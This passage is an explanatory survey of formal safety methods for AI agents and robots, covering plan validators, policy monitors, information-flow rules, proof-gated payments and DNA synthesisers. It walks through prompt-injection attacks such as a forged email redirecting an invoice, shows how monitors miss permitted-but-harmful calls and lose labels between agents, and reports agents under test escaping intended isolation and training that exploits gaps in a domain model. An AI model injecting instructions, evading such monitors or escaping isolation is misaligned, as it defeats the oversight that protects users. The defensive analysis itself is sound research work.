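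The map can also be wrong. In one test, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the collision. A person the sensors missed would not have had this protection.

Related systems address other weaknesses. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a system called SELP generates several formulas for the same instruction and takes a vote. Voting should remove occasional errors, but not a misunderstanding that most of the formulas share. Robot programs that branch or repeat can't be checked in a single pass through a list of steps, so another method converts the program into an automaton and uses a model checker to examine every state the automaton can reach. *T3 Planner* (2025) also checks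 positions and timing, which a plan made only of named rooms leaves out. Richer rules take more computation to reason about. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that reasoning in common forms of temporal logic can become intractable in the worst case, although checking one short, fixed plan remains easy.

### Domain models written by language models

A general assistant receives requests from so many areas that experts could not write a domain model for each. A language model could write them instead, but what it writes can be well formed and still wrong. In *Planetarium* (2024), GPT-4o translated descriptions of simple planning problems into PDDL. About 94% of its translations looked valid, but only 24.8% were correct. Dantas and colleagues report accuracy of 24.8% to 34.2% for translations on one benchmark and call specification the bottleneck for checking agents' plans.

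Newer models and narrower tasks give much better results. Balyo and colleagues supplied a human-written domain model and asked six language models to translate only the goal. Between 92% and 96% of the answers were correct. Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct answer was to say so. Each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45. Such errors matter a great deal for safety because the formal goal can leave out part of the request. If someone asks the robot to bring the tea without waking her, and the domain model has no fact about sleep, a translator might keep only "the cup stands in the bedroom".

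*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) is more ambitious because it also uses language models to write the formal description that a conventional planner then uses. With GPT-5.4, the method solved every problem in three of four sets of planning puzzles and over 90% in the fourth. But these puzzles come from a well-known benchmark, so the results provide little evidence of how the method would perform in a household that nobody has described formally.

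An unnecessary precondition in the domain model makes the validator reject good plans, which is annoying but usually safe. Omitting a precondition or harmful effect is more dangerous, because the validator then accepts bad plans. *SPAR* (2025), which generates domain models for drones, tests for both kinds of error by checking whether plans made with the generated model work in a reference model, and whether the reference plans work in the generated one. This test requires a correct reference model, which a new domain lacks.

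Without one, errors are hard to find. *Text2World* (2025) asked a language model to judge whether generated domain models contained errors of meaning, such as letting someone unlock a door without a key. The language model was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A successful plan is also weak evidence that a domain model is correct. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) found that a faulty action may go unnoticed until a plan exposes it. In one case, the language model added a wine bottle to a cabinet although nobody had seen one there, and the solver produced a plan that failed in the simulator.

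Mistakes in the domain model also become more dangerous if developers train on the validator's results. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes SafeGen-LLM, a system that rewards a language model according to whether its plans violate preconditions, break safety rules or reach the goal. This should produce better plans if the domain model is right. But if the domain model omits a hazard, training may favour plans that exploit the omission, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

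### "No harm comes to humans"

One example in the guaranteed-safe AI paper is a household robot for people who need support at home. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to clean rooms, organise items, bring things to people and move safely around them, "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Its world model covers the layouts of homes, the variety of household tasks and the constraints on its behaviour. The description doesn't mention the people's bodies or what they might do.

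The tea example has the same gap. Its states record only where the robot and the cup are, whether the hand is empty and whether the door is open, so no state can represent harm to a person. The validator would approve the plan even if the tea were boiling and the person in bed had a severe tremor, because the model includes neither fact.

Someone could add the tea's temperature and a rule that the robot may not leave a drink above 60°C beside the bed, and the validator could enforce that rule without exception. But it would need another rule for a cup that contains the wrong medicine, another for a wet patch on the floor, and so on. RoboGuard automates this work by having a language model apply "do not harm anyone" to whatever is on the map. Its formulas still refer only to the robot's actions and the places and objects on the map, and the proof does not cover any harms that RoboGuard misses.

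Specific rules can still be useful. A proof that the robot never enters an occupied bathroom, or never carries a knife through the hall, protects people from particular accidents as long as the map is accurate. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise those guarantees, but not the one in the example.

### Plans that people carry out

A robot normally attempts the steps it receives, even if it fails at some, while a person can leave out steps, change their order or do something else entirely. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that it is easy to mistake an abstract "wedding plan" for an executable one when nobody intends to carry it out as written. They also mention travel books compiled largely from language models' output, which disappointed buyers who had taken them for usable plans.

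Modelling people nondeterministically, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, works better here than it did for open-ended advice, because one can list ways a person might depart from a set of steps. Suppose an itinerary has ten restaurant meals and a budget of $1,000. If the traveller may skip any meal, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the trip. Skipping a meal never raises the cost, so a proof that the full itinerary stays within budget covers them all. If the traveller may also switch to restaurants that cost up to $40 more per meal, the solver can allow for this by capping the planned cost at $600.

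Other properties are more fragile. A traveller who misses the first flight is in the wrong city for every later step, and a reserve in the budget doesn't fix that. The plan would need an alternative for each connection the traveller might miss, and then for the connections in those alternatives.

With a medication schedule, the same problem affects safety. Suppose the limit is six tablets a day, and the plan is two in the morning and two in the evening. A patient who skips a dose stays below the limit, and one who forgets she has taken a dose and repeats it takes six, which is still allowed. A patient who repeats both doses takes eight. The validator can prove that the plan tolerates one repeated dose, but it can only assume that the patient will remember well enough not to repeat both.

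## Agents that act only through verified tools

A validator can't approve a complete plan in advance if the agent must see the result of one step before choosing the next, as an agent handling someone's email often must. Each step then has to be checked as it comes up. A policy monitor, which is a program outside the model, does this by allowing or blocking each tool call according to written rules.

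The agent works in a loop:

1. The model reads the user's request and the results so far, and proposes a tool call, such as "send this text to this address".
2. The monitor compares the call's arguments with the rules. Some rules also refer to the history, so the monitor keeps a record of earlier calls.
3. If the rules allow the call, the tool runs and its result goes back to the model. Otherwise the tool doesn't run, and the model receives a refusal and can try something else.

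If every effect of the agent passes through this loop, a rule such as "no payment above €500" is guaranteed to hold, even if an attacker controls the model. Enforcing the rule requires no world model because it concerns only the agent's outputs. The amount is a separate argument, so the monitor can read it directly instead of translating prose into logic.

The checks can be fast. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor under which tasks of three to five tool calls had median times of 1.3 to 3 milliseconds, including the tools' own running time. Refusing a call usually leaves things as they were, but it can also do damage, for example by leaving a bill unpaid.

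### Three things to prove

"Verified tools" can refer to proofs about three different objects: the tool's code, the monitor's code and the rules.

The methods used to verify any other program can also prove that a tool's code does what its description claims and nothing else. The monitor relies on that description. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool without listing all its effects, the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

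A proof about the monitor's code shows that the monitor applies the rules as written. The core of Agenra is a Lean program whose functions have such proofs. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) prove similar facts about a monitor for coding agents. For example, adding a permissive rule never cancels a prohibition, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

The rules also need a proof, because sensible rules can have consequences that their author didn't intend. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The monitor searches a list of permissions from the top and uses up the first one that fits. The list reads "delete B, once" and then "delete A, once". Someone then widens the top entry to "delete A or B, once". If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the top entry. It can then delete A a second time, which nobody wanted, but it can no longer delete B.

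Agenra includes a checker for such revisions. On 51 revisions that the researchers wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that kept every legitimate task possible and none of the 30 that didn't. The checker does not test whether a revision is safe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two keeps every old task possible but also allows a second email.

Tether's policy for coding agents has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that seven safety properties follow from them. One is that if an agent's context, the text the model works from, starts without secret data, it never gains any, however many actions the agent takes. The proof is by induction on the number of actions. In Tether's model, only two of the eleven kinds of action bring new data into the context, reading a file and receiving something over the network. The rules block both if the data are secret, so a context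 that is free of secrets before an action is still free of them afterward. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

### Single calls and sequences

The simplest rules apply to one tool call at a time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as "allow a Slack message if the recipient is Alice". The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to make a payment (the trigger) and the amount exceeds a threshold (the condition), the rule might require the user to confirm (the response).

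No single set of rules suits every request, since an agent that books flights needs different permissions from one that summarises email. Progent therefore has a language model write rules for each request and revise them as the agent learns more. An attacker might trick this model into granting too much, so a solver compares each new set of rules with the old one. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't, they take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that the rules P allow, this gives

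A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ ...

between one approval and the next. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but not that the initial rules were right or that the approver made good decisions.

Rules that check each call separately miss some dangers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of individually ordinary calls. For example, reading the customer list and emailing a supplier are both ordinary, but emailing the supplier straight after reading the list may leak customer data. The temporal logic used to guard robots can also express rules about the order of calls. *MENTOR* (2026) combines such rules with limits on arguments, and when it blocks a call, it returns feedback on which call has to come first or how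 to correct the arguments. It relies on a language model to label requests and results written in ordinary language, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision.

Other rules limit how many times an agent can take an action. For example, Agenra can limit an agent to one email per task. A failed attempt counts toward the limit because a mail program may report an error after sending the message.

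The same tool call can be harmless at one moment and harmful at the next. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a status report to a public site, copies the company's confidential inventory into the report file, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, so to allow the first and block the second, the monitor has to track what the file contains and where those contents came from.

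### Prompt injection

Knowing where data came from matters most when someone is trying to deceive the agent. Prompt injection is an attack that uses a written input to make a language model follow instructions it shouldn't. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instructions in an email, web page or other source that the agent will read while working for somebody else. The programmer Simon Willison and others independently coined the term "prompt injection" in the summer of 2022, according to a passage quoted in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

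The attack works because the user's request and everything the tools return reach the model as one long text. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in emails or filter out suspicious ones, and both reduce the number of successful attacks, but neither guarantees that every attack will fail. An ordinary sandbox doesn't solve the problem either. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the model send private data in an email that looks plausible.

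### Information-flow rules

Information-flow rules limit what an attacker can gain even if the attacker fools the model. Every piece of data carries a label, and a monitor uses the labels to decide whether to allow each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in a system called FIDES, where each label records whether the data come from a trusted source and who may read them.

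When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it:

(*t*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*t*₂, *R*₂) = (*t*₁ ∧ *t*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

Here *t* is true for trusted data, *R* is the set of permitted readers, and ⊔ means "combined with". If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

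Two rules provide most of the protection. The agent may take an action with consequences only if trusted data alone led to it, and it may send data only to people listed as permitted readers of that data. Together, these rules prevent untrusted data from determining where private data go.

Applied directly, these rules make an agent almost useless. Nobody can tell which parts of a language model's context influenced its output, so once the model has read one untrusted email, the monitor must treat everything the model proposes as untrusted. When Costa and colleagues enforced the rules on an ordinary agent, its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%.

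Willison proposed a remedy, the Dual LLM pattern, which splits the agent into two models. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. The planning model refers to an email by a name such as "email 1", and a program inserts the content when a tool needs it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, which implements this pattern as a program. The planning model writes a short Python script for the whole task before any tool runs, and an interpreter executes the script and tracks where each value came from. FIDES instead lets the planning model choose each step as it goes, and hides only the data that would make that model's context less trusted or more confidential. To get information from a hidden email, the planning model can query the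 quarantined model and restrict the answer, for example to yes or no. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction.

### Sending an invoice

Suppose a user asks her email assistant to send the March invoice to her customer Dana and to answer the question in Dana's latest email. The request includes Dana's address, *D*. The latest email in Dana's name asks whether the price includes delivery. It also claims that the accounts department has moved and that invoices should now go to another address, *X*, which belongs to an attacker.

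An unprotected agent might well send the invoice to *X*. With information-flow rules, the task runs as follows:

1. The planning model sees only the request. It decides to fetch the invoice, fetch the email, have the quarantined model draft an answer, and send the answer and the invoice to *D*.
2. A tool fetches the invoice from the company's accounts. The monitor labels it as trusted and readable by the user and Dana.
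3. Another tool fetches the email. It is untrusted, since anyone can write an email, so the planning model doesn't see the text.
4. The quarantined model reads both and drafts a reply. The reply is untrusted because the email was.
5. The planning model proposes the call that sends the message, and the monitor checks each part of it.

| Part of the call | Where it comes from | Label | Rule | Result |
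|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, *D* | The user's request | Trusted | Must be trusted | Passes |
| Attached invoice | Company accounts | Trusted; the user and Dana may read it | The recipient must be a permitted reader | Passes |
| Text of the reply | Quarantined model | Untrusted; the user and Dana may read it | The recipient must be a permitted reader | Passes |

If *X* had ended up as the recipient, the call would have failed, because *X* comes from an email and is untrusted. The monitor doesn't have to recognise the email as a fraud. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) makes this idea of security precise by comparing the real agent with a reference agent that runs under the same monitor but only follows its plan. The system is insecure if an attack gets the real agent to make an allowed call that the reference agent could not have made. Here the reference agent can send the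 invoice only to *D*.

The rule would also block *X* if Dana really had moved. The user could then confirm the new address, or the company could name a source it trusts for addresses. In a similar example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, the recipient's address may come only from a particular directory lookup. If somebody has tampered with the directory, the monitor will apply this rule correctly but require the wrong address.

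The text of the reply is still vulnerable. The email could cause the quarantined model to write that Dana should pay into a different bank account, and the monitor would let this through because the rules allow an untrusted reply. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well, but then the assistant couldn't base a reply on anything a customer had written.

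An attacker can also influence which branch of a plan the agent takes. If the user had added "and if she asks for February's invoice, send that too", a forged email could cause the agent to send the second invoice, though it would still go to *D*. Branches can also leak information. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data doesn't change what outsiders can see. But the sequence itself may depend on the secrets. If the assistant writes to Dana only when her account is overdrawn, anyone who sees that it wrote to her learns that the account is overdrawn. A stronger property would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

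### How well the published systems work

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Some of the data in these accounts contain injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work to test CaMeL on recent models.

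| System | Who writes the rules | What the developers proved | Attacks, without and with the system | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as tested by Peters-Gill and colleagues | A model writes each plan; developers can add data rules | Untrusted data can't add steps to a single agent's plan | 12.9% and 0.2% succeeded | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed, on a different benchmark |
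| FIDES, by Costa and colleagues | Developers | Explicit secrecy | 152 and 0 succeeded | Tasks completed fell from 84% to 50% |
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | A language model, plus general rules from people | Permissions don't grow without approval | 39.9% and 1.0% succeeded | Little loss, according to its developers |
| Agenra, by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues | The application's developers | The core enforces the rules | 15 and 0 of 20 succeeded, with one model | None in this test |
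| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | The researchers, with a language model's help | Seven consequences of the rules | Blocked all 344 attacks in its scope | Stopped 4.7% of harmless runs |

The attack figures are all measurements, even when a proof accompanies them, and they often depend on something the proof doesn't cover.

FIDES stopped every attack partly because of how its developers assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. Nobody has a list of future attacks on a real inbox, so someone has to work out which fields an outsider can write to. The count of zero successful attacks also leaves out those that changed a text without changing the agent's actions, such as the altered bank details in the invoice example.

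Much of the lost usefulness in FIDES was intentional. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to pay a bill. The user wants the file to determine where the money goes, which the rule forbids. Other failures came from the model handling hidden data poorly, and these should become rarer. When o1, a stronger model, replaced the GPT-4o used in the main tests, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%.

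Shi and colleagues tested Progent with an imaginary user who approves every request for more permissions. Monotonic confinement offers no protection against such a user, so the fall to 1.0% mainly shows how well the language model wrote rules. A careful user would do better, and only 6% of the updates needed approval, so reviewing them wouldn't be much of a burden. On another benchmark, ASB, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

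CaMeL's guarantee about an agent's plan comes from its design, since the planning model finishes the script before any untrusted data arrive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that strong guarantees about where data go are harder to establish, even in CaMeL's restricted version of Python, because of language features such as exceptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data rules, so their tests covered only the plan. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points of usefulness, compared with 21.6 on average, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve.

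One of those models, GPT-5.5, resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for this result to show that monitors are becoming unnecessary. They cite a large study in which attackers who adapted to their targets succeeded against every frontier model tested. A proof about the plan also covers attackers who adapt in this way.

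Agenra's trials show how a proved monitor can be worse than an unproved one. The task was to send the public parts of a report to one person. Agenra's original rules required the text to be public but didn't require it to come from the program that removes the confidential parts. When the researchers replayed calls that agents had proposed during the trials, Agenra allowed five that contained other public text. The researchers' simple hand-written guard, which had no proof, blocked all five. Agenra blocked them too once its developers had added the missing rule. In the live trials, both guards stopped every attempt to send the raw report, but the attacked agents still often failed to do their job. One model completed only 5 of 20 tasks, with or without a guard.

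Tether's result applies only to runs in which it can follow every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined its rules on runs from the benchmarks, so the rules might do worse on unfamiliar tasks. On the same runs, the language-model monitor built into the coding assistant Claude Code caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's rules in writing, it stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught only 89.2% of the attacks, because it applied the rules inconsistently.

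Users and organisations set the rules in AgentSpec. Its developers tested it on code execution, robots and autonomous driving, so the evidence for it also consists of measurements.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the rule-writing. A language model turns a request in plain English into a small program that checks the agent's tool calls, together with a contract that states what must be true before and after the program runs. A verifier then proves that the program fulfils the contract. The user can settle ambiguities in the request, but if no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading. A language model also supplies the program's inputs while the agent works, which might include the role of a person requesting data from a hospital database. If the model mistakes a receptionist for a doctor, the program will give the receptionist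 a doctor's permissions, even though it has been proved to fulfil its contract.

Rules can also make an agent more useful. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that FORGE raised the share of successful attempts at six selected airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98%. A language model translated the companies' written policies into FORGE's rules, and people reviewed the rules. Six selected tasks are weak evidence, but the result is plausible because an agent that learns why a tool call broke a policy can correct the call.

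### Agents that employ other agents

Many systems divide work among several agents, and protecting each agent separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads a database, another sends messages, and a third coordinates them. CaMeL protected all three, but the coordinator put a summary of the database into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. An instruction injected into the database could therefore make the messaging agent send private data to an outsider.

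The same could happen to the invoice if one agent read Dana's email and passed its content to another as part of an instruction. The content would lose its "untrusted" label, and *X* would count as an address from the user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If agents call each other as tools, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and each agent can pass on what it receives, then some request lets untrusted data shape an agent's plan. They propose sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached to the data. In their tests, this removed the last 0.2% of successful attacks and reduced usefulness by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

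### What the rules don't cover

A permitted call can serve a harmful purpose. FIDES and Progent protect the user from outsiders, but they assume that the user is honest and so do not stop a user from harming others. If the invoice is fraudulent, every check in the table above still passes. An attacker can also work within the permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into favouring their product among several valid options. A coding agent needs permission to edit code, and it can use that permission to insert a flaw. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make.

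Text shown to the user is another gap. Progent doesn't cover it, and FIDES by default treats it as having no consequences. Suppose the user asks for a summary of her inbox, and the assistant repeats a claim from an attacker's email that Dana's new address is *X*. If the user then types "Send the invoice to *X*," the monitor treats the address as trusted because it came from her, and the invoice goes to the attacker. Keeping labels attached between agents doesn't help, because the label is lost when the user types the address herself. The assistant could warn her that the address came from an unverified email, but whether this protects her depends on how she reacts, which nobody can prove.

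The guarantee applies only to actions that reach the monitor, so every action must pass through it, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. Agenra's developers assume this requirement is met, and they acknowledge that their software doesn't isolate an agent that can run arbitrary code. The requirement is especially hard to meet for an agent with a command line, since a single command can start a program that reads files and contacts other computers.

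Tether deals with this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holding back its network requests. It observes what the command does and applies the changes only if the rules allow them. Sistla and colleagues haven't proved that Tether correctly translates these observations into the actions that the rules mention, but they tested this with randomly generated sequences of file operations. They also have to trust the operating system and the isolation. Where Tether can't follow an action, as with databases and background programs, it can only block the action or ask the user, which affects a further 36% of the runs in one benchmark and 72% in the other.

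Isolation can fail in practice. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how agents under test reached outside systems that their developers had intended to isolate them from. A proof about a monitor's code or rules cannot exclude such a failure, because it covers only calls that reach the monitor. Extending the guarantee would require a model of the computer and network around the agent that includes every other way out. Such a model is more realistic for an email assistant that has ten fixed tools and cannot run code than for a coding agent, which needs to run programs that nobody has seen before.

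## Proofs required only for high-consequence actions

One could require proofs only at the few devices and services that an agent would usually need to cause a catastrophe, and leave most of its work unverified. Stealing millions, making a virus or blacking out a city usually requires access to a bank, a laboratory or a grid's control system. It is hard to list every way out of the computer on which a coding agent runs, but fewer routes lead from there to a catastrophe. The agent could still write emails, search the web and edit files without proofs, but a bank would refuse a large transfer that arrived without a proof certificate.

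Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed this design in *Provably safe systems*, before they co-authored the guaranteed-safe AI paper. Secure hardware on a device, which they call a provable contract, checks whether a proposed action meets a formal specification and lets the device act only if it does. As with proof-carrying code, whoever wants the action must supply the evidence, and checking it takes little computation.

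A policy monitor sits between one agent and its tools, so it doesn't protect against other agents, or against the agent it monitors if that agent bypasses it. A gate inside a DNA synthesiser applies to everyone who uses the machine, human or AI. It also doesn't have to change when a new AI model comes out. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this an advantage of some guaranteed-safe approaches, because developers can spread the effort of writing a specification over many AI systems.

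Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and hazardous biological laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories and supply chains that produce them. Several proof requirements can guard against the same threat. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design, make and spread a virus. The design software, the AI chips, the DNA synthesisers and the drones would each require a proof, so the attackers would have to get past all of them.

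Even a simple lock cannot make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics", which is how Tegmark describes the aim in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A lock that opens to a secret 128-bit number also opens to a lucky guess, although the chance is only about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ per attempt.

The lock also shows a weakness in Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is the only path to controlling powerful AI. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it must exist, and a powerful AI may well find it. But the lock is safe in practice, even though nobody can prove that it never opens to a stranger, because finding the number would take far too long. Cryptographers prove results about how hard an attack is, and this seems a better standard for gates than proof that an attack is impossible.

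A gate can also work as specified and give no protection. Tegmark and Omohundro recount that for 15 years, the code that guarded American nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that the missiles launch only with the right code would have been valid throughout those years, even though the code was easy to guess.

### Choosing the actions

Suppose an agent handles the administration of a small biotechnology company. It answers email, keeps the calendar, pays suppliers, orders DNA and manages the staff's computer accounts. To decide where to demand proofs, the company could proceed as follows:

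1. Rank the actions by their worst outcome and by whether anyone could undo it. A wrong calendar entry is trivial and easy to correct. Nobody can unsend an embarrassing email, but the damage is usually limited. A large payment or a dangerous DNA order can do severe damage that nobody can reverse.
2. For each action near the top, write down the states that must never occur.
3. Choose a certificate that rules those states out and that honest users can realistically supply.
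4. Set a time horizon, meaning the period that the certificate has to cover.
5. Define what happens when the gate refuses, and check that this is safe too.

An action's rank doesn't depend on how often the agent takes it. DNA orders would come first even if the company placed two a year and sent 10,000 emails.

Account management also belongs near the top, even though changing permissions harms nobody by itself. An agent with administrator rights might be able to switch off the gate or rewrite its rules. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose "provable meta-contracts", which are gates on changes to other gates. A meta-contract could, for example, require a vote before anyone raises a payment limit.

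Here is how the choices might look for four kinds of device:

| Device | Forbidden state | Certificate | Time horizon | On refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system | More than £50,000 of payments without a proof in 30 days | Proof that a payment matches a signed order and delivery note, and that nobody has paid it before | Any 30 days | The money stays in the account |
| DNA synthesiser | The machine makes a sequence that nobody has approved | A biosafety board's digital signature on the exact sequence | One order | The machine makes nothing |
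| Grid battery | The charge falls below a reserve | Proof that a backup generator can still take over in time | A few hours | The generator starts |
| Computer accounts | An agent gains rights that nobody has approved | Proof that the new permissions allow nothing outside an approved list | Until the permissions expire | The old permissions remain |

The company needs a detailed world model only for the battery. The other three certificates concern records, signatures and permissions, which a program can check directly. Requiring proofs for only a few actions therefore takes much less work than modeling everything the agent might affect, but most of these proofs don't guarantee the final outcome.

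No verifier checks the ranking. One can imagine a terrible outcome for any action, even sending an email, so somebody has to decide which outcomes are plausible enough to count. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he would rather people spent their time directly on this kind of threat modelling than on world models. For the payment system and the accounts, most of the work is probably threat modelling, and the proof only ensures that nobody can ignore the results of that work.

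### Limits on the running total

Suppose the company requires a proof for each payment above £10,000. An agent could then make 1,000 payments of £9,999, totalling nearly £10 million, without any proof.

The rule therefore has to limit the running total. Let *U* be the sum of all payments without a proof in the last 30 days. A new payment of *x* pounds needs no proof only if

*U* + *x* ≤ 50,000.

If the payment system always applies this rule, payments without a proof can't total more than £50,000 in any 30-day period, however the agent divides them up.

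If the limit reset each calendar month, the agent could spend £50,000 on 31 January and another £50,000 on 1 February. If each of 20 agents had its own limit, they could spend £1 million between them. The system also has to count payments it has accepted but not yet sent, or two large payments arriving at the same moment could both pass. If the company has accounts at two banks, a gate at only one of them can't enforce the limit, because neither bank has a record of the total.

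Most of the company's spending will exceed £50,000 a month, so proofs for ordinary payments have to be easy to produce. The AI can easily prove that the amount, supplier and invoice number match a signed order and delivery note, because it only has to point to the records. But this doesn't prove that anyone delivered anything, so the payment will still pass if an employee signs a false delivery note.

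Harm can also add up across laboratory orders, so the gate on a synthesiser has to check a customer's orders together. Small probabilities add up too. If each certificate allows a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, 10,000 certified actions may carry a combined chance of up to 1 in 100. A regulator could set a yearly limit on this total risk and have the gate subtract each action's bound from what remains. This would fit Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion that society specify how often per year it will accept adverse events of a given size.

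### What a DNA synthesiser could guarantee

The most disputed example of a gated device is the DNA synthesiser. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI for biochemical design would make only what was "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a "bioengineering agent" that would screen DNA by verifying, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease.

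Critics doubt that anyone can write this world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises Dickson as arguing that predicting how harmful a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't even understand all the DNA in the human body.

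Defenders reply that they are claiming less than this, though their claims differ. In a comment under Ammann's essay, Omohundro says he and Tegmark never meant that a machine would work out by itself which sequences are safe. They assumed a list of permitted sequences, for instance from a biosafety board, and the proof would show that the machine makes only those. Their 2023 wording makes the critics' reading understandable, but the claim about a list is much more plausible.

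Dalrymple and colleagues describe another modest version, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", and count it among the easy tasks that need no complex specification. This is hard to reconcile with their other example, in which an AI judges the risk of any sequence, and critics can fairly object to one example while accepting the other.

Ammann's claim is more ambitious. She would check whether any protein that a virus encodes could help it enter a human cell. In principle, this check could cover sequences that no expert has assessed, without requiring a simulation of the whole body.

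Each version has its own weakness:

- A list of permitted sequences blocks everything new, including harmless research, until the board has looked at it. A laboratory that designs new sequences every week would spend much of its time waiting.
- A list of forbidden sequences lets new research through, but also new hazards that nobody has listed yet.
- A bound on cell entry depends on biology that nobody can yet model well enough, and Ammann agrees that her plan is too hard for current capabilities. It also covers only infection, while the specification by Dalrymple and colleagues includes toxic chemicals.

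Ammann would use her test as part of a larger defence. Biologists would develop an antibody in advance for every protein that the test flags, synthesisers would reject any sequence for which no antibody is possible, and a monitoring system would check the environment for remaining threats. This would allow some useful medicines that the test alone would block. She presents the plan as an illustration of what might become possible and admits that it lacks the detail to convince everyone.

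For the near future, lists are the only realistic option. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem of safety, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. A list also moves the problem, from the machine to the biosafety board. The board seems a good place for it, because the board can take its time over each sequence and an AI system that sends orders to the machine can't use arguments to get around the list.

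SecureDNA, a related system already in use, compares DNA synthesis orders with a database of hazards while keeping both secret. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), each synthesis machine receives a certificate that accompanies every screening order. The certificate identifies the machine but does not prove that the sequence is harmless. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues formally analyzed the system's protocols for the first time and found a weakness in how its parts identify each other, which a later version has fixed. Even a perfect result would not have shown whether the database contains the right hazards, because the formal analysis covered only the messages between the system's parts.

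### Proving that a backup can still take over

Gating a physical process, such as the battery in the table, poses a different problem because the process continues after each decision. A command that looks safe now may lead to a situation that nobody can fix later. To approve the agent's whole strategy in advance, the verifier would have to predict everything the agent might do for months.

Engineers avoid this with the simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simpler backup, called the baseline controller. Before each command, a decision module has to prove only that the baseline controller could still recover afterwards. If the module can't prove this, it switches to the baseline controller.

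In the original design, engineers must also prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its baseline controller can be an unverified neural network, because it only proposes plans, which the decision module checks.

In this design, a sequence of commands is *permanently safe* if following it and then repeating its last command forever keeps the system within its limits at every step, whatever disturbances occur. A command is *recoverable* if a permanently safe sequence still exists after it, whatever disturbances occur.

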